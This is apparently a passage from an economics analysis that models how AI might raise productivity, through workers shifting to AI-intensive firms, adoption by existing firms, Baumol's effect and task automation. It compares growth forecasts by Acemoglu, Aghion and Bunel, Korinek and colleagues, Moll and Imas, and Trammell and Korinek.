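t = (1/g) × ln[s₁(1 − s₀) / (s₀(1 − s₁))]

years. From 10 to 50 percent, the logarithm is ln 9, or about 2.2, so the shift takes 22 years if g is 0.10 and 4.4 years if g is 0.50.

Now suppose AI-intensive firms are 50 percent more productive than the rest. If they employ a share s of all workers, average productivity is 1 + 0.5s times that of an ordinary firm. As s rises from 10 to 50 percent, the average rises from 1.05 to 1.25, a gain of 19 percent.

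| g | Years from 10% to 50% | Average growth added per year | Fastest growth added in any year | Workers who must move per year at the halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 22 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 0.20 | 11 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 5% |
| 0.50 | 4.4 | 4.0% | 5.1% | 12.5% |

The last column suggests why a g of 0.50 would be hard to sustain. More than 12 percent of all workers would have to move in the same direction in one year. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in normal times the number of workers who leave a job for unemployment each year is about 11 percent of employment. Many others move directly from one job to another, but most of these moves cancel out.

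The companies that spend heavily on AI in Ramp's data provide a rough estimate of g. Their headcount was about 32 percent above the comparison group's after a year and a half, which implies a g of about 0.19. At that rate, such companies would take about 12 years to go from 10 to 50 percent of workers, adding 1.5 percent a year to productivity. But they employed only about 2 percent of the workers in the sample. Getting from 2 to 10 percent would first take another nine years, in which productivity would rise by just 0.4 percent a year. The estimate of g is probably too high, since small companies like these can grow at rates that large ones cannot, and AI may not have caused all of their hiring.

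As a check, if minimills made about 1 percent of American steel in 1960, their rise to half the market by 2000 corresponds to a g of about 0.11.

Reallocation also cannot raise average productivity above 1.5, which is 43 percent above where it started, unless AI-intensive firms keep improving. Gaining the full 43 percent over 15 years would add about 2.4 percent a year.

Even this may be too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the leaders keep gaining share until they have no rivals left. In the standard model of competition described earlier, if σ is 5, a 50 percent lead in productivity raises a firm's share of its industry's workers from 10 to 36 percent, and then the share stops rising. In that case, the gain from reallocation would be about 12 percent.

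### When existing firms adopt instead

Existing firms could reach the same ceiling by redesigning their own work. New methods often spread in the pattern that the formula above describes, slowly while there are few users to learn from and then faster. Suppose ordinary firms become AI-intensive at the rate b × s, so that more of them convert as examples become more common. The share of workers at AI-intensive firms then follows

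ds/dt = (g + b) × s × (1 − s)

and reallocation accounts for g / (g + b) of the gain.

| g (reallocation) | b (adoption) | Years from 10% to 50% | Gain in productivity | Part due to reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 4.4 | 19% | All |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 4.4 | 19% | One fifth |
| 0 | 0.50 | 4.4 | 19% | None |

National productivity would follow the same path in all three cases, but concentration would differ greatly. For example, in an industry of ten firms with equal workforces, one of them AI-intensive, the HHI based on output is about 1,020. It rises to about 3,800 if the AI-intensive firm expands until it has half of the workers, but only to about 1,040 if four other firms copy it instead.

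Light use of AI is spreading quickly. The Census Bureau's adoption rate rose from 18 percent at the end of 2025 to 25 percent in November 2026, which corresponds to a b of about 0.5, well above the g of 0.19 at heavy spenders. But light use does not make a firm 50 percent more productive, and nobody has measured b for firms that redesign their work. If established companies take as long to reorganize as the older American factories took to recover from adopting AI, that b could be lower than g.

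#### How long an early lead lasts

Whether followers catch up depends on how fast they copy the leader and on how much being ahead helps the leader pull further away. Suppose a leading firm improves 5 percent a year faster than its rivals through its own efforts. Each year the rivals also close a fraction c of the gap by imitation, while being ahead (for example by having more data) lets the leader widen the gap by a fraction r. Next year's lead, in logarithms, is

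next year's lead = (1 + r − c) × this year's lead + 0.05

If c is larger than r, the lead settles at 0.05 / (c − r). Otherwise, the lead grows without limit.

| Gap closed by imitation (c) | Gap added by being ahead (r) | Leader's eventual advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 40% a year | 0 | 13% |
| 20% a year | 0 | 28% |
| 20% a year | 10% a year | 65% |
| 20% a year | 25% a year | No limit |

The values of c come from Syverson's survey, in which a plant typically kept 60 to 80 percent of its TFP lead from one year to the next. An early lead in using AI would therefore become lasting dominance only if being ahead helped a firm a great deal. At a c of 20 percent, a firm with a 10 percent lead would have to gain at least two percentage points a year from being ahead to maintain that lead.

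Companies that develop AI could meet this condition more easily, because they can use their own models to speed up their research. But their rivals may also imitate them faster. Carollo and colleagues report that openly available models, many of them from China, are improving quickly and seem to be gaining market share, although few American businesses use them yet.

### Baumol's effect

The calculations so far treat the economy as one industry, but AI will improve some kinds of work much more than others. As things like software get cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on things like haircuts and nursing care, where productivity rises slowly. Economists call the resulting drag on growth Baumol's effect.

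Suppose two sectors each start with half of all spending. AI raises productivity by 20 percent a year in one, while productivity in the other rises by 1 percent a year. The table uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the sectors, so people buy somewhat more of whatever gets cheaper, but its share of spending still falls.

| Years | Share of spending on the sector AI improves | Growth of the whole economy |
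|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 10 | 28% | 6.3% |
| 20 | 13% | 3.5% |
| 30 | 5% | 2.0% |

By year 30, growth has fallen by four fifths, even though technology is improving as fast as it did in year 0. Baumol's effect also limits what reallocation can add. If AI-intensive firms took over industries that make up 30 percent of spending and raised productivity there by the full 43 percent, the economy would gain only about 11 percent.

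#### How much work AI must do before growth takes off

Economists disagree about how severe this drag will be. Charles Jones compares the economy to a chain of tasks that is only as strong as its weakest links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will not speed up much until AI can do the vast majority of the weak-link tasks.

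Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this idea to past US growth. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so past automation raised growth mainly by shifting tasks to the faster-improving machines. Even so, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), they project that output will be only 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

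In the model from Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth accelerates massively within five years, usually even when the bottlenecks are made much tighter. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year once AI does around 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Epoch AI calls such a fast acceleration far too aggressive to be plausible.

A simple version of these models helps to explain the disagreement. If AI does a share w of all tasks at no cost, and the workers it replaces move to the remaining tasks, output is multiplied by

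1 / (1 − w)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Share of tasks AI does for free | Output if tasks cannot replace each other (σ = 0) | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 70% | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |

Most of the gain comes near the end in both columns, as Jones argues. But at a σ of 0.5, output is several times larger when AI does half of the tasks, which is closer to Epoch AI's result. Takeoff speed, or how quickly growth accelerates once AI can do a large share of work, therefore depends on σ and on how quickly w rises. Both columns overstate the gain because they assume that AI does its tasks for free and that displaced workers move immediately.

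### What growth forecasts assume

Experts disagree more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but GDP growth of only 2.5 percent a year.

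Two influential forecasts of how much AI will raise TFP in ten years differ tenfold, even though both use the same formula, which multiplies four numbers. One is by Daron Acemoglu and the other is by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists their inputs side by side.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
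| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The second row gives the assumption about diffusion. Replacing Acemoglu's figure with Aghion and Bunel's 50 percent, while keeping his other numbers, would raise his forecast to 1.4 percent. Diffusion therefore matters, but less than the share of tasks that AI can affect. Both forecasts leave out new products and faster research.

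#### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues use a similar approach but let AI improve and spread over time. Their paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI, though they don't assign probabilities to their scenarios. They assume the US economy would grow 2 percent a year without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
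| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where firms use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP gain by 2030 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP relative to an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Even the substantial scenario has faster growth than any year of the dot-com boom. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms invest in the machines that replace workers. The extreme scenario depends heavily on this investment. If the supply of capital responded only a third as strongly to higher returns, GDP would be 21 percent higher instead of 32 percent. Unemployment reaches 11.9 percent in this scenario because workers cannot change occupations fast enough. The model includes Baumol's effect, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks.

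All three scenarios start from the same estimate of AI use in mid-2026, when AI affected 14 percent of tasks and people used it for about a tenth of that work. With the substantial scenario's other assumptions, the equations imply that AI had by then raised TFP by about 0.3 percent, and labor productivity by about 0.9 percent once the extra capital is included. The pickup since mid-2022 totals nearly 3 percent, so AI would explain up to a third of it, which is more than the Federal Reserve staff suggest. The scenarios hardly diverge before 2028, so today's national data can't show which one is most accurate.

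Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults how capable AI would be by 2030 and how widely people would use it. Feeding the answers into the model gives median growth of 5.3 percent, about twice the 2.5 percent that the public expected when Karger and colleagues asked about growth directly. People may not realize how much growth their own expectations about AI imply, or the model may overestimate how much growth capable AI would produce.

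#### The case against double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are improving explosively but think growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They suggest thinking about how rich people will be before thinking about growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent a year, it would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30.

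They argue that double-digit growth requires five things to happen together:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

If each of the five conditions had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, all five would hold about 17 percent of the time. But they are probably linked, since an AI that could automate most work quickly would probably be good at research too. That makes the combination more likely than independence would imply. Moll and Imas's second condition, Baumol's effect, may be the hardest to meet while people still want things that only people can provide.

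#### Full automation

Growth theory allows much faster growth if AI and robots can do every job. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, illustrate this with the production function

Y = A × K + B × L

where K is machines, L is workers, and A and B are their productivities. Today, adding machines without workers soon stops helping, because somebody has to operate them. In this equation machines can replace workers completely, so A is simply the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The economy can then grow as fast as machines can copy themselves, and growth keeps accelerating if A rises.

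Scarce land and other natural resources would slow AI-driven growth. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if these resources earn 5 percent of income and machines earn the rest, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by 0.05. Technological progress of 1 percent a year would then produce growth of 20 percent a year, compared with about 1.5 percent when machines earn a third of income. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a compendium by Tom Cunningham, includes a similar estimate by Korinek and Donghyun Suh that full automation within 20 years would raise growth to about 18 percent a year.

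Automating research alone would probably do less. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that new ideas get harder to find so quickly that AI researchers could not sustain even steady growth without a growing population. The evidence for software and computer chips is more favorable, and progress in those fields could bring full automation sooner. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. They acknowledge that this is probably too low because their model leaves out some ways AI could speed up its own development.

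### Firms in the growth forecasts

None of these forecasts accounts for productivity differences between firms. The formulas in Acemoglu and in Aghion and Bunel add up savings on tasks, regardless of which firm performs them. Korinek and colleagues assume perfectly competitive markets and leave differences in how well firms can adopt AI to future versions. Trammell and Korinek's production equations treat the economy as a single producer.

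The assumption about diffusion therefore covers both channels without separating them. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, the share of affected work done with AI follows the same S-shaped curve as the share s above. That share could rise because existing firms use AI for more of their work or because firms that already use it take work from the rest. For it to rise from 10 percent in mid-2026 to 20, 40 or 60 percent at the start of 2030, g + b must be about 0.23, 0.51 or 0.74, respectively.

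| Scenario | Required g + b | Most that reallocation could supply if g is 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.23 | 82% |
| Substantial | 0.51 | 37% |
| Extreme | 0.74 | 26% |

A g of 0.19 is probably too high, so these percentages probably overstate how much reallocation can contribute. For growth to reach 5 percent or more by 2030, most existing firms would have to learn to use AI well, because the firms that use it best are still too small to take over the others' work by then. If established firms are slow to reorganize, the gains could still come, but over decades instead of years.

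Full automation would weaken this argument. A firm whose machines do all the work can take over a rival's customers without hiring anyone, so the limit on how many workers can change jobs in a year would no longer apply. The firm would still need customers willing to switch and enough computing power and equipment to serve them. Competition that fast could also reduce innovation. Trammell and Korinek point out that a firm profits from a new idea only until a better one replaces it. If AI shortened that period to a few weeks, firms would have much less reason to pay for the research that keeps growth going.
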